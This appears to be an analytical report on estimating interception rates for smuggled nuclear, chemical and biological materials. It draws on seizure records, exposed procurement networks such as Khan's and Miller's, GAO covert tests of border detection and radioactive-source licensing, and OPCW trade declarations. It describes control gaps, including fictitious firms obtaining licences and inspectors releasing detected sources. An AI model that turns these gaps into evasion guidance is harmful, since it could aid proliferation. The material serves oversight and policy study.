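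Without a measured recovery rate, the missing amount could be anywhere between 20 kg, if police recovered half of the material, and 380 kg, if they recovered 5 percent. The published range of 90 to 250 kg falls within these bounds, and the recalculation does not show that it is wrong. But it is a range of reasonable guesses, so its ends are not confidence limits.

The linked seizures are stronger evidence that some material escaped, because in the Czech and Georgian series more HEU turned up after an earlier seizure. This inference doesn't depend on a formula, but it can't be used to estimate how much material is still at large.

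Better forensic data could improve these estimates. Link and colleagues recommend recapturing marked individuals when a population estimate matters, and isotopes can serve as marks that a thief can't remove from uranium. Governments could compare every sample they hold, including those from secret seizures, and work out how many separate stocks they came from. If most new seizures matched known stocks, there would be less reason to fear many undiscovered thefts. The comparison wouldn't reveal the size of each stock, and it would miss any stock from which nothing had been seized.

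## Prosecutions and procurement networks discovered after the fact

Seizure records don't show which transfers succeeded. That information sometimes becomes public years later, when a war, a confession or a search warrant exposes a procurement network, the set of firms and intermediaries that buys controlled goods for a weapons programme while hiding the end user. If investigators find that a network made 40 deliveries and had two shipments seized, its interception rate was 2 out of 42, or about 5 percent. This calculation requires no statistical model, but the rate applies only to that network and is accurate only if the record of its shipments is complete.

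### Iraq's purchases before 1991

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council made Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors then spent years working out who had supplied them. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) gives the results for everything except the nuclear programme, which was the IAEA's job. (UNMOVIC was the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 2002 to 2003.)

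From the mid-1970s to 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items that Iraq used directly in its chemical, biological and missile programmes. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled transactions. Around 95 percent of the precursor chemicals Iraq used to make its chemical weapons came from abroad. Three foreign companies supplied a total of 85,000 artillery projectiles and 53,500 rockets for the chemical programme, some as parts.

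Many of these purchases were probably lawful, so not all of them should count as smuggling that the authorities missed. Until the mid-1980s there were no international controls on exports of dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology. Some governments began to license exports of certain chemicals in 1984, after a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. A group of exporting countries started to coordinate these rules in 1985, and seven states agreed on similar rules for missiles in 1987. An interception rate for Iraq should start from those dates, but UNMOVIC does not break its totals down by year.

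The best figure for illicit deliveries is probably the 1,000 tons or more of precursors that Iraq bought through the chains of middlemen it built up as controls tightened. Usually the amount that got through is unknown. Here it is roughly known, but UNMOVIC does not say how many tons governments stopped. If they stopped 100 tons, the interception rate by weight was at most 9 percent, and if they stopped 1,000 tons, it was at most 50 percent.

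Export controls also had effects that don't show up in seizure counts. Iraq's chemical programme ran short of precursors in the late 1980s, and its biological programme failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated plant. Most of these deals presumably collapsed because a government refused a licence or a supplier backed out, before customs officers had anything to seize. But the biological programme took most of its production equipment from Iraqi facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes, which intercepting every new shipment of equipment wouldn't have prevented.

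UNMOVIC describes evidence from suppliers and their governments, intelligence from other states, markings on crates, bank accounts, and interviews with people ranging from senior managers to truck drivers. The list may be incomplete, because some governments refused to disclose what they had sold. Iraq knew that the inspectors had outside information but not exactly what it was, so it often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. Suppliers also helped the inspectors find dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared.

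In principle, an analyst could compare Iraq's list with the suppliers' list and use capture-recapture to estimate how many purchases were on neither. The estimate would probably be too low, because Iraq had a strong incentive to declare what it guessed the inspectors already knew, which would make the overlap too large. Outsiders can't make this estimate. UNMOVIC's longer account, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, omits the suppliers' names and draws on a declaration Iraq itself made in 2002.

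The 1990 UN trade embargo on Iraq made illicit imports easier to define. Between 1993 and 1995, a foreign buyer working for Iraq's missile establishments sent several shipments of guidance parts towards Iraq through a third country. That country intercepted one and later also gave parts from earlier deliveries to the UN, so one seizure led to evidence of several shipments. From 1999 to 2002, when there were no UN inspectors in Iraq, at least 380 missile engines arrived despite the embargo. Nobody has published how many shipments carried them, so they can't be used to calculate the share of shipments caught.

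Iraq's nuclear programme was an even bigger surprise. There had been press speculation about secret nuclear work but no hard information, according to an IAEA account of the first inspections. The inspectors uncovered an enrichment programme that was expected to produce large amounts of HEU by the mid-1990s, according to exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear trade. Iraq was importing the means to make HEU, so even a complete record of HEU smuggling would not have revealed the programme.

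Few other countries are likely to produce such a list. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes Iraq as the only country to have explained in detail how it illicitly bought goods for a nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. Iraq did so after losing a war, under orders from the Security Council. A paper that Iraq submitted to the IAEA in the 1990s puts the nuclear inspections alone at 5,057 inspector-days.

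### The Khan network and the BBC China

A. Q. Khan, who led much of Pakistan's work on uranium enrichment, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Most countries that enrich uranium use centrifuges to do it. The network's deals with Iran began in 1987, and Libya began receiving equipment in 1997. The network's best-known loss came in October 2003, when German and Italian authorities diverted a cargo ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

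By the time of the seizure, the network had been making deliveries for about 16 years. Libya told IAEA inspectors that in 1997 it had received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200. It later obtained drawings for a nuclear weapon and ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. All three customer countries had received goods before the seizure, so if cases are counted by customer, the authorities stopped none in time.

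Counting only the containers on the BBC China gives a much higher interception rate. The authorities stopped five of the six containers of centrifuge parts, or 83 percent, while the sixth stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004. That rate fairly measures one operation based on good intelligence, but it is a very poor guide to the previous 16 years. A rate by weight would also overstate the authorities' success, because the ship carried tons of machine parts, while the weapon drawings, which may have been the most dangerous thing the network sold, weighed almost nothing.

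The public record has no full list of the network's shipments to all three customers, so nobody can calculate what share of them was intercepted. The seizure's effect is also hard to judge. It probably helped persuade Libya to give up its programme, but Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons since that March.

### The UN panel on North Korea

In 2009 the Security Council appointed a panel of experts to investigate violations of its sanctions on North Korea. The panel collected reports of seizures and also looked for shipments that had already arrived. In 2018 it reported more than 40 previously unknown shipments from North Korea to Syria between 2012 and 2017, including some for the organisation responsible for Syria's chemical weapons. The year before, it had reported that two states had intercepted shipments to Syria.

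Two stops against more than 40 deliveries would be an interception rate of less than 5 percent. Counting the Syria-bound cargo that other governments had seized earlier in the period would raise the rate, and counting deliveries the panel missed would lower it. The panel almost certainly missed some, because it had no power to search ships or demand documents and depended heavily on what governments chose to tell it.

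In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April. Eleven countries, not including Russia or China, set up a monitoring team outside the UN later that year. A fall in documented shipments since then would be only weak evidence that North Korea is sending less.

### Jacob Miller's 67 customers

A recent American case comes closer to a list of individual parcels. On 5 October 2026, prosecutors announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026) that Jacob Miller had admitted importing plutonium from Russia without authority. WRGA's *Massachusetts felon pleads guilty after DOJ says he sold Russian plutonium* (2026) reports that he sold it by post to about 67 customers between 30 December 2020 and 31 March 2025. The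 Moscow Times' Russian-language report, *В США начали судить американца, который торговал купленным в России плутонием* (2026), gives the number as at least 67, in the United States, Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

The amounts were tiny. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Supports of Its Motion for Pretrial Detention* (2025) describes the product as plutonium-239 from a Soviet smoke detector but doesn't give a weight. Even if each customer's sample contained one gram, which is surely far too high, the 67 samples together would contain less than 1 percent of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

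John Gilbert, a scientist quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FBI continues to track down plutonium allegedly sold by Hadley man* (2025), doubted that the samples were plutonium. He thought that the Soviets would have needed all their plutonium for other things, and that americium was more likely. He was probably wrong, since Miller has now pleaded guilty and the IAEA has recorded dozens of incidents involving plutonium smoke detectors and similar sources. But he was right that the samples were far too small to make a bomb.

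State regulators found Miller selling depleted uranium online in 2014 and ordered him to stop, and two FBI agents interviewed him about it in 2015. He opened his own web shop in 2017 and advertised plutonium there by name. Prosecutors traced five payments for plutonium made between June and October 2023, and the FBI searched his home on 8 April 2025 for evidence of illegal imports. The memorandum doesn't explain what led the FBI to investigate the plutonium.

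#### What 67 deliveries could prove

Suppose that Miller sent each customer one parcel, that every parcel had the same chance *p* of interception, independent of the others, and that none was stopped. The chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)⁶⁷. At an interception rate of 1 percent, it would happen about half the time. At 10 percent, it would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which it would happen 5 percent of the time:

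(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/67) = 4.4 percent

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of parcels, gives 4.5 percent.

This result would rule out an interception rate of 5 percent or more, but it depends on all the assumptions, starting with the claim that no parcel was stopped. Prosecutors counted customers who bought plutonium, and the published accounts don't say whether every parcel arrived. If one of the 67 was stopped, the upper bound rises to 6.9 percent. Some customers may also have ordered more than once, which would lower the bound.

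A much bigger problem is that the parcels' outcomes may not be independent. All 67 came from one sender, who presumably packed them in much the same way. If they succeeded or failed together, they provide about as much evidence as one parcel.

Most of the parcels seem to have been domestic, though no source gives the split. Domestic parcels don't pass through customs, so they reveal almost nothing about border controls. Canada, Japan and Switzerland must have received at least three parcels between them. Miller's own purchases from Russia also crossed a border, but the number of those parcels is not public either. The upper bound depends heavily on how many independent border crossings there were:

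| Independent parcels, none stopped | 95 percent upper bound on the interception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 67 | 4.4% |

Even a reliable figure for these parcels wouldn't apply to HEU, since a smoke-detector source is far smaller than anything a bomb-maker would need. If we count networks rather than parcels, the authorities did catch Miller, though only after more than four years of plutonium sales.

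Miller also sold thallium, a metal toxic enough to be dangerous even in a small parcel, to about 71 customers. The Moscow Times reports that one of them was later accused of murdering a neighbour, whose body contained a lethal concentration of thallium.

### Networks that never reach court

Some parcels of this kind do get stopped. In May 2023 Australian officers held a package on arrival to check it for radioactive items, then began investigating several earlier imports by the same man. According to the Australian Border Force's *Warning to consumers to check import regulations* (2025), he had imported plutonium, depleted uranium and other radioactive materials since December 2022. The seller is not named, and nothing public connects the case to Miller.

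An interception rate calculated from the seized shipments in such cases and the earlier ones that investigators discover will usually be too high, because it leaves out everyone who stopped before being caught. Suppose that 100 networks each plan to send ten shipments, and each shipment has a 10 percent chance of interception. The first seizure ends a network, and investigators then discover everything it had already sent. On average, about 65 networks would be caught, and the rate calculated from their shipments would be about 22 percent.

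| | Networks | Shipments sent | Shipments stopped | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 65 | 303 | 65 | 21% |
| Never caught | 35 | 350 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 653 | 65 | 10% |

An analyst with perfect court files for all 65 prosecuted networks would still get a rate twice the true one, because the 35 networks that finished their business would not be in any file.

Networks discovered without a seizure can bias the estimated interception rate downwards. The inspections of Iraq followed a war, and a shop that openly advertises plutonium can attract attention before any parcel is seized. The longer a network survives, the more deliveries it makes and the more chances there are for someone to expose it. Khan's network became notorious because it had supplied three countries. An average over the famous cases would therefore probably understate the interception rate, but nobody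 knows by how much.

### What a count of prosecutions measures

Even a network that the authorities catch may be hard to find in court records. Prosecutors first charged Miller over ammunition and firearms, according to the title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hadley Man Arrested for Unlawful Possession of Ammunition and Firearms*. His April 2025 indictment had one count for ammunition and one for explosives, according to Amherst Bulletin's *Judge denies motion to release Hadley man ahead of trial* (2025). The plutonium sales appeared only in the supporting allegations, so a researcher who searched for nuclear charges that summer would have missed the case.

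Prosecutors had good reason to start with the ammunition charge. Miller's earlier convictions barred him from having ammunition, and agents had found a box of it by his bed. An illegal import is usually harder to prove, especially if the law requires evidence that the seller knew who would use the goods. UNMOVIC found that some of Iraq's suppliers knew what their goods were for and others did not. A supplier who didn't know may have committed no crime, even though the weapons programme still got the equipment.

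The number of cases also depends on how often prosecutors use a law. Australia passed its nuclear safeguards act in 1987, but nobody was sentenced under it until April 2025, 38 years later, when the man whose parcel was stopped in 2023 became the first. This record doesn't show that nobody had illegally imported nuclear material into Australia before, or that the problem has grown.

The number of transfers also varies from case to case. Miller is one defendant with one count of importing nuclear material, but he had at least 67 customers. A table of export-control convictions would give him the same weight as someone who tried and failed to send a single machine part abroad. Such a table measures completed prosecutions, and calculating an interception rate would also require the number of shipments stopped and delivered in each case.

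Cases also take years. The Australian was sentenced 23 months after officers stopped his package. Miller pleaded guilty more than five years after his first known plutonium sale, and his sentencing is set for January 2027. Convictions in 2026 therefore partly reflect smuggling in 2020 and 2021.

### Transfers that the authorities watched

Authorities may have known about a delivery that succeeded. Police and intelligence services sometimes let a shipment continue to identify the buyer or find the rest of the network. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in February 2004 that American spies had penetrated Khan's network over several years. Some of the deliveries that seem to have escaped detection may have been deliberately allowed to continue.

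Suppose a network sends 100 shipments. The authorities stop 10, watch another 30 go by and never learn of the other 60. The interception rate is 10 percent, but the detection rate is 40 percent, and the authorities could perhaps have stopped every shipment they detected. The detection rate matters more to someone planning a single purchase of HEU, because no sensible government would let enough HEU for a bomb go through in order to trace it.

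This is a good reason not to treat the interception rate of an exposed network as the limit of what the authorities could do. But agencies have an incentive to say afterwards that they were watching all along, and outsiders can rarely check. Watching can also fail. The CIA had infiltrated Khan's network, yet a container of centrifuge parts still reached Libya five months after the seizure. Goods that arrive while the authorities wait are as useful to the buyer as goods nobody saw.

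Iraq is a better test of how much governments knew, because inspectors could compare the information they were given with what they later found on the ground. Other states gave them very specific intelligence about Iraq's contacts with middlemen and suppliers. Some governments had therefore been watching at least part of the trade. But the scale of the nuclear programme came as a shock, so it seems unlikely that governments had watched most of the purchases and chosen to let them through.

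In Miller's case, the FBI was searching for evidence of plutonium imports on 8 April 2025, so it must have known about them before that day. His last known sale was on 31 March. Agents may have let some of the final parcels through while they built their case. If so, those parcels should not count as undetected, but prosecutors have published nothing that settles the question.

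## Covert tests of border detection and licensing

In a covert test, auditors try to get past a control without warning the people who operate it. They know how many attempts they made and how many failed, so they can calculate an interception rate directly. No other evidence on smuggling allows this, not even a well-documented case like Jacob Miller's. But the auditors' attempts may differ from those of real smugglers, and only a handful of results are public.

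### Two border crossings in 2005

GAO's *Border Security* (2006) describes a test on 14 December 2005 in which two teams of undercover investigators simultaneously drove radioactive sources into the United States, one from Canada and the other from Mexico. Portal monitors, which are large fixed detectors that vehicles drive past, detected radiation at both crossings. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspectors pulled both cars aside and also detected the sources with handheld instruments, but they let both cars into the country with the sources still inside.

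GAO found that the inspectors had followed most of CBP's policy, so carelessness is a poor explanation. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources lawfully, so an inspector who finds some has to decide whether the load is legitimate, and a more sensitive detector doesn't help with that decision. Suppose monitors detect 95 percent of illicit sources and inspectors stop 20 percent of those detected. The interception rate is then 19 percent. Perfect monitors would raise it to 20 percent, while doubling the share that inspectors stop would raise it to 38 percent.

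An inspector who identified HEU in a private car would presumably not have let it through, so the interception rate of zero out of two may be too pessimistic for HEU. The detection rate of two out of two probably overstates how often HEU would be detected, because HEU is only weakly radioactive and GAO chose an isotope known for its strong radioactivity.

GAO said the investigators had carried enough radioactive material for two dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of such material, disagreed because its threshold for concern was much higher. CBP accepted that it needed a better way to check licences. FreightWaves' *CBP says it will tighten procedures for clearing radioactive imports* reports that a senior official promised Congress a process within about 30 days.

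### The licensing and purchasing tests

American buyers need a licence from the NRC or a state regulator for all but the smaller radioactive sources. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO applied for two licences in the names of fictitious companies. The NRC granted one in about four weeks, and two suppliers then offered to sell to the company. GAO withdrew the other application after a state examiner said she would visit the company's premises, which did not exist. It seems fair to count this as a stop, because a real impostor with no premises would have had the same problem.

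The NRC quickly suspended the licensing programme, and it issued new guidance to examiners 11 days after GAO told it about the test. From 2008 it directed its regional offices to visit all unknown applicants before granting a licence, and the states soon had to do the same.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a second round of tests, in which investigators applied for three licences. They leased empty premises and did not make them look like a working business, so a careful official visiting the sites should have refused all three applications. Officials refused two and granted the third, and two vendors then agreed to sell to the licensed company. On the NRC's blog, White (2016), a health physicist at the agency, stressed that GAO had succeeded "in only one case". The NRC sent letters to the 37 states that issue their own licences, ran extra training and set up two working groups.

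The regulator that granted the licence was rated satisfactory in every area of its latest NRC review. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight, partly because of problems with its licensing staff. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be wary of using routine review scores in place of covert tests.

In the third round, investigators placed real orders. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American vendors shipped radioactive material to a fictitious company. The investigators refused delivery, so the material went back to the sellers. Each order was for a Category 3 quantity, the middle of the IAEA's five categories. That amount can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours. A third order, to a foreign vendor, failed because the vendor contacted the state regulator, which recognised the fraud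 and called the FBI.

GAO's summary mentions only the two purchases that succeeded, while NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* also counts the one that failed. The interception rate was zero out of two without the failed purchase, or one out of three with it. I would include it, since a real buyer would have been caught. But that vendor did more than the rules required, which makes this weak evidence about what other vendors would do.

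The NRC sent reminders to licence holders and planned a rule change that would take until at least the end of 2023. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of "dirty bomb" danger*, the NRC saw no case for an emergency rule, which might have disrupted medical, academic and industrial work. GAO thought the possible economic damage from a dirty bomb justified acting at once.

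### ABC News and the depleted uranium

In 2002 and 2003 the American broadcaster ABC News shipped the same cylinder of depleted uranium, weighing just under 15 pounds (6.8 kg), into the United States by sea. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Effectiveness of Customs and Border Protection's Procedures to Detect Uranium* (2004), the authorities had marked both shipments as high-risk. Officers inspected the second one and released it. Officials picked out the right cargo but never found the uranium, whereas in the 2005 crossings the equipment detected the material and inspectors let it through.

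The test angered officials. A customs spokesman, quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *ABC tests U.S. border security by smuggling case of uranium*, said the public wanted his agency to focus on "real threats, not fake ones". In ABC News' *How Secure Are U.S. Borders?* (2003), Asa Hutchinson, a senior homeland security official, accused the reporter of trying to carry out a hoax.

Federal officials' more serious objection was that the test used the wrong material. They told the Los Angeles Times that depleted uranium is harmless and not a valid substitute for weapons-grade uranium (*Hahn Calls for U.S. Funds to Shore Up Waterfront Security*). ABC News' *New Report Reveals Gaps in Port Safety* (2004) quotes the department as saying that its equipment at the time could have detected highly enriched uranium. Tom Cochran, a physicist at the environmental group that lent ABC the cylinder, disagreed: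 "If they can't detect that, then they can't detect the real thing."

The inspector general's public summary doesn't settle the argument, and the full report is classified. CBP's position, as recorded in the summary, is that depleted uranium and HEU have distinctly different radiation signatures. According to the summary, the agency's portal monitors are sensitive enough to detect both, though certain factors reduce that ability, and the procedures of the time were inadequate to detect the depleted uranium. The shipments are good evidence that screeners missed uranium in two containers they already had reason to suspect, but much weaker evidence that they would have missed HEU.

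### What two or three attempts can show

For two independent attempts that both get through, the calculation used for Miller's 67 parcels gives this 95 percent upper bound on the interception rate, *p*:

(1 − *p*)² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − √0.05 = 78 percent

Two missed detections rule out a nearly perfect border but not a fairly good one. Both attempts would succeed 81 percent of the time if the true detection rate were 10 percent and 49 percent of the time if it were 30 percent, so the result only slightly favours the lower rate.

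The table applies the same reasoning to all five tests. Each end of a range is a separate 95 percent limit.

| Test | Control | Attempts | Stopped | Possible interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, 2002–2003 | Screening of sea cargo | 2 | 0 | 0–78% |
| GAO, 2005 | Inspection at land borders | 2 | 0 | 0–78% |
| GAO, reported 2007 | Licensing | 2 | 1 | 3–97% |
| GAO, reported 2016 | Licensing | 3 | 2 | 14–98% |
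| GAO, reported 2022 | Checks on buyers | 3 | 1 | 2–86% |

Pooling the first two rows would give zero out of four and lower the upper bound to 53 percent, but that bound would apply to an average of two different controls. The 78 percent upper bound for the GAO crossings may be too low because both teams used the same method on the same day. The two crossings may therefore count as little more than one attempt, for which the upper bound is 95 percent.

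It takes 25 tests to tell an interception rate of 10 percent from one of 30 percent by the usual standards, which allow a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference. The analyst would conclude that the rate is the higher one if officers stopped at least six of the 25. That would happen 3 percent of the time if the true rate were 10 percent and 81 percent of the time if it were 30 percent. Other questions need more tests:

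| Aim | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Tell 10% from 30% | 25 |
| The same, with at most a 5% risk of either error | 41 |
| Show that a reform raised the rate from 10% to 30% | about 62 before and 62 after |
| Estimate a national rate to within 10 percentage points | 85 |
| Estimate a national rate to within 5 percentage points | 243 |

GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) calculated the last two figures for the 655 sites where CBP could run such tests, assuming that one test is enough to show whether a site will catch a source. If officers at the same site sometimes catch a source and sometimes miss it, the figures could rise to 97 and 385.

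### CBP's own tests

CBP has run far more covert tests than GAO has. GAO counted 144 CBP tests at 86 locations between fiscal years 2006 and 2013. An attempt counted as stopped only if an officer detected the source and intercepted it, which is the right definition for an interception rate. If CBP had chosen the sites at random and nothing had changed over the eight years, 144 tests would have been enough to estimate the national interception rate to within about 8 percentage points.

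CBP chose test sites for their size and traffic, because managers asked for a test, or to follow up earlier results. Inland checkpoints made up 5 percent of the sites but received 31 percent of the tests. If checkpoints stopped 40 percent of attempts and other sites stopped 80 percent, the raw results would give a rate of 68 percent, although the average across all sites would be 78 percent. Reweighting could correct for the large share of tests at checkpoints, but not for managers asking for tests at places they already worry about.

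Even a random sample of sites would not give the detection rate for real smugglers, who may choose their crossings carefully. If most of them go to the weakest tenth of sites, the national average greatly overstates how often they are caught. GAO recommended that CBP choose its tests according to risk, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but would make a national average harder to calculate.

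CBP also had little money for covert tests. It had $1 million over five years for tests of all kinds, not counting staff, and spent some of that on areas such as document fraud and agricultural inspections. In contrast, it had spent over $2.5 billion since 1995 on radiation detection equipment, training and testing. It ran at most 42 nuclear and radiological tests in a year, about half the number GAO calculated was needed for a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

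### Whether testers resemble smugglers

GAO's investigators were trained to handle radioactive material and did not risk years in prison if an inspector became suspicious. Many of the sellers in the known HEU cases were amateurs and might well have done worse under questioning. A state-backed procurement network could do better than the investigators, who relied on public information and had little time to practise.

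Auditors also work under limits that smugglers don't. GAO designed its 2016 applications to fail, and in 2022 it dropped a planned test of import controls because it couldn't guarantee that the material would stay with a shipper it had vetted. CBP doesn't run covert tests of weaknesses it already knows about or beyond the technical limits of its detectors. These exclusions are reasonable for testing whether staff follow procedure, but the resulting interception rate probably overstates the chance of catching a well-informed smuggler. Most of CBP's tests also used ordinary radioactive sources, and only one or two a year used a stand-in for weapon-usable material.

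Covert tests also leave out the search for a buyer, which is when police usually catch nuclear smugglers. GAO's investigators had nothing to sell and no accomplice who might inform on them. Their results therefore measure the chance of being stopped at one check when nobody has tipped off the authorities. Later sections cover combining several checks and similar tests of companies that sell synthetic DNA.

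### What changed afterwards

The corrective actions after the 2005 crossings took much longer than 30 days, and GAO found in both 2008 and 2018 that CBP had not properly carried them out. In the 2018 audit, GAO reported that airport officers had failed to verify the licences for some shipments. CBP then changed its procedures. GAO wanted to test those changes in its 2022 investigation but abandoned the import part, so there seems to be no public covert test of whether they work.

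Licensing stopped one of two attempts before the reform and two of three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better evidence of improvement is that the site visits the NRC had made standard were an important factor in both later refusals.

CBP has not always followed up its own tests. Between 2007 and 2014, its testing division issued only three reports on ports of entry, none of which covered checkpoints. The agency tracked the recommendations in those reports, but not the corrective actions from tests that the reports left out. Repairs are hard to retest without a record of them, so the agency could find a weakness and never learn whether anyone had fixed it.

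### Why most results are secret

The public version of GAO's 2014 report says that success rates differed between types of facility but omits the rates. GAO's 2022 report also has a restricted version with more detail. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Review on Recommendations from Audit of Procedures to Detect Uranium* (2007) is public only as an unclassified summary.

Agencies have a good reason to keep the results secret, since smugglers could use a list of success rates by site to decide where to go. But secrecy also protects agencies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which motive applies. A single national figure, published with the number of tests, would reveal much less, but it could mislead readers unless CBP also explained how it chose the test sites.

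The published results are probably a biased sample. Congress tends to ask for tests where it suspects a problem, and a broadcaster has less reason to report its own test if customs officers find the uranium. The published tests may therefore make controls look worse than they are. CBP's secret results could have the opposite bias, because CBP decided not to test known weaknesses.

GAO's 2022 investigation appears to be the latest covert test of these controls with public results. GAO's *Border Security* (2026), testimony given to Congress in January, examines the scanning of vehicles at land ports and draws on a report that calls for better performance data. It audits CBP's programme rather than testing it covertly, so it can't supply an interception rate. In April, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposed changes to the NRC's security rules for Categories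 1 and 2, but GAO's 2022 purchases were in Category 3.

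## Why chemical and biological transfers leave so little data

There is no chemical or biological equivalent of the ITDB for nuclear material, and setting one up would not be enough to produce an estimate, because having a drum of industrial solvent or a freezer of bacterial samples is usually legal. Having HEU without authorisation, by contrast, is almost certainly a crime, whatever the holder meant to do with it.

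The lawful trade is also very large. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses outside weapons, and states trade them only in small amounts. Those in Schedules 2 and 3 go into products such as plastics and textiles. States declared trade of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,300 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty (OPCW, 2025). Many other dual-use chemicals are not on any schedule.

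A radiation monitor can detect some nuclear material inside a closed vehicle. Chemicals and microbes give off no comparable signal, so an officer would have to open the container and test the contents, and the test would usually confirm that the label is accurate. Some transfers never reach a border post, because people can send technical know-how by email.

Whether a purchase of dual-use goods is illicit often depends on the buyer's purpose, which can change after delivery. An analyst would then have to decide whether a sale that was lawful at the time had become an illicit transfer months later.

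The US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that the United States now designates illicit fentanyl, an opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). A count of American "WMD seizures" using this definition could be almost entirely drug cases.

### What governments report

In 2024, OPCW inspectors visited 200 of the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection. They recorded no "uncertainties", although 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. These inspections check whether a declared plant is doing what its government says it does, and are not designed to find a buyer who has no declared plant.

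The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. It also has no standing system of verification, so states rely on reporting to show good faith, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026). In September 2025 President Trump promised to pioneer an AI system to verify compliance, but the paper describes such ideas as largely untested.

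States report on biological weapons controls through two main channels. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they can submit voluntary annual "confidence-building measures", which cover topics such as laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and national laws. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials away from non-state groups, and to report on the laws and controls it uses to do so.

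| Reporting channel | Record | States |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (189 states, to mid-2025) | Every year since 2020 | 60 (32%) |
| | Some years since 2020 | 76 (40%) |
| | Only before 2020 | 18 (10%) |
| | Never | 35 (19%) |
| Resolution 1540 (193 states, 2022 review) | Initial report | 185 (96%) |
| | Additional information | 124 (64%) |
| | National action plan | 38 (20%) |

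Smith and colleagues attribute most of the missing reports to short-staffed administrations, not political resistance. But even full reporting would not help much in estimating an interception rate. A Resolution 1540 report can show that a country has banned unlicensed pathogen exports, but it doesn't have to include the number of people who attempted them.

Countries that have laws may also fail to enforce them. The US Treasury cites international evaluations in which fewer than 20 percent of jurisdictions showed effective controls on the financing of weapons programmes.

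National customs and licensing records come closer to counting attempts, but they also include shipments that are later released. According to a 2018–2019 document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Dutch customs held back an average of about 100 shipments a year of strategic goods and related goods under sanctions. Customs released many of these after the exporter met the requirements, for example by getting the missing licence. If customs released 80 of the 100, it stopped 20, and some of those may have come from honest exporters who gave up on the paperwork.

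Licence denials have a different bias. An exporter who applies for a licence tells the government what is being shipped and to whom, so a careful smuggler would avoid applying. A denial may well prevent a dangerous sale, but dividing denials by applications gives the refusal rate among exporters who applied, not the share of illicit transfers that are caught.

### Mismatched declarations

The most promising chemical data come from comparing countries' export and import declarations. If one country declares that it exported 100 tonnes of a chemical to another, the second should declare that it imported 100 tonnes. A shortfall could mean that someone diverted part of the cargo.

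States declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023, of which 807 were above the threshold for declaration. The exporting and importing states' figures disagreed for 567 of those 807, or 70 percent, and the disagreements involved 89 states. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stimson Center in Washington, gives a rate of 75 percent for 2023 and attributes it to the OPCW, but the OPCW's published counts support the lower figure. The study's rates for earlier years range from 66 percent in 2017 to 74 percent in 2020 and 2021, so the 2023 rate was not unusual.

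Most of the explanations that Vestergaard and colleagues collected from governments and industry are innocent:

- Someone misplaces a decimal point or enters the wrong identification number for a chemical.
- Two countries apply different thresholds or rounding rules.
- A company doesn't realise that a mixture, often a flame retardant, contains a scheduled chemical.
- A company inside a customs union doesn't report a sale to another member, because customs law doesn't treat it as an export.
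- The goods go directly from one country to another, but a company reports the location of the firms that signed the contracts.
- A government counts the permits it issued, including those for shipments that the exporter later cancelled.

National officials then try to settle the differences with their foreign counterparts. This can take more than a year, and some never get a reply.

With so many errors, a mismatch is very weak evidence of diversion. Suppose that 8 of the 807 transfers, about 1 percent, involved diversion, and that all 8 produced a mismatch. An investigator who picked a mismatch at random would have a 1.4 percent chance of finding one of them. The quantities are no more helpful, because a 1 percent error in the declared Schedule 3 trade would amount to about 5,700 tonnes. The American plutonium accounts have the same problem on a much smaller scale.

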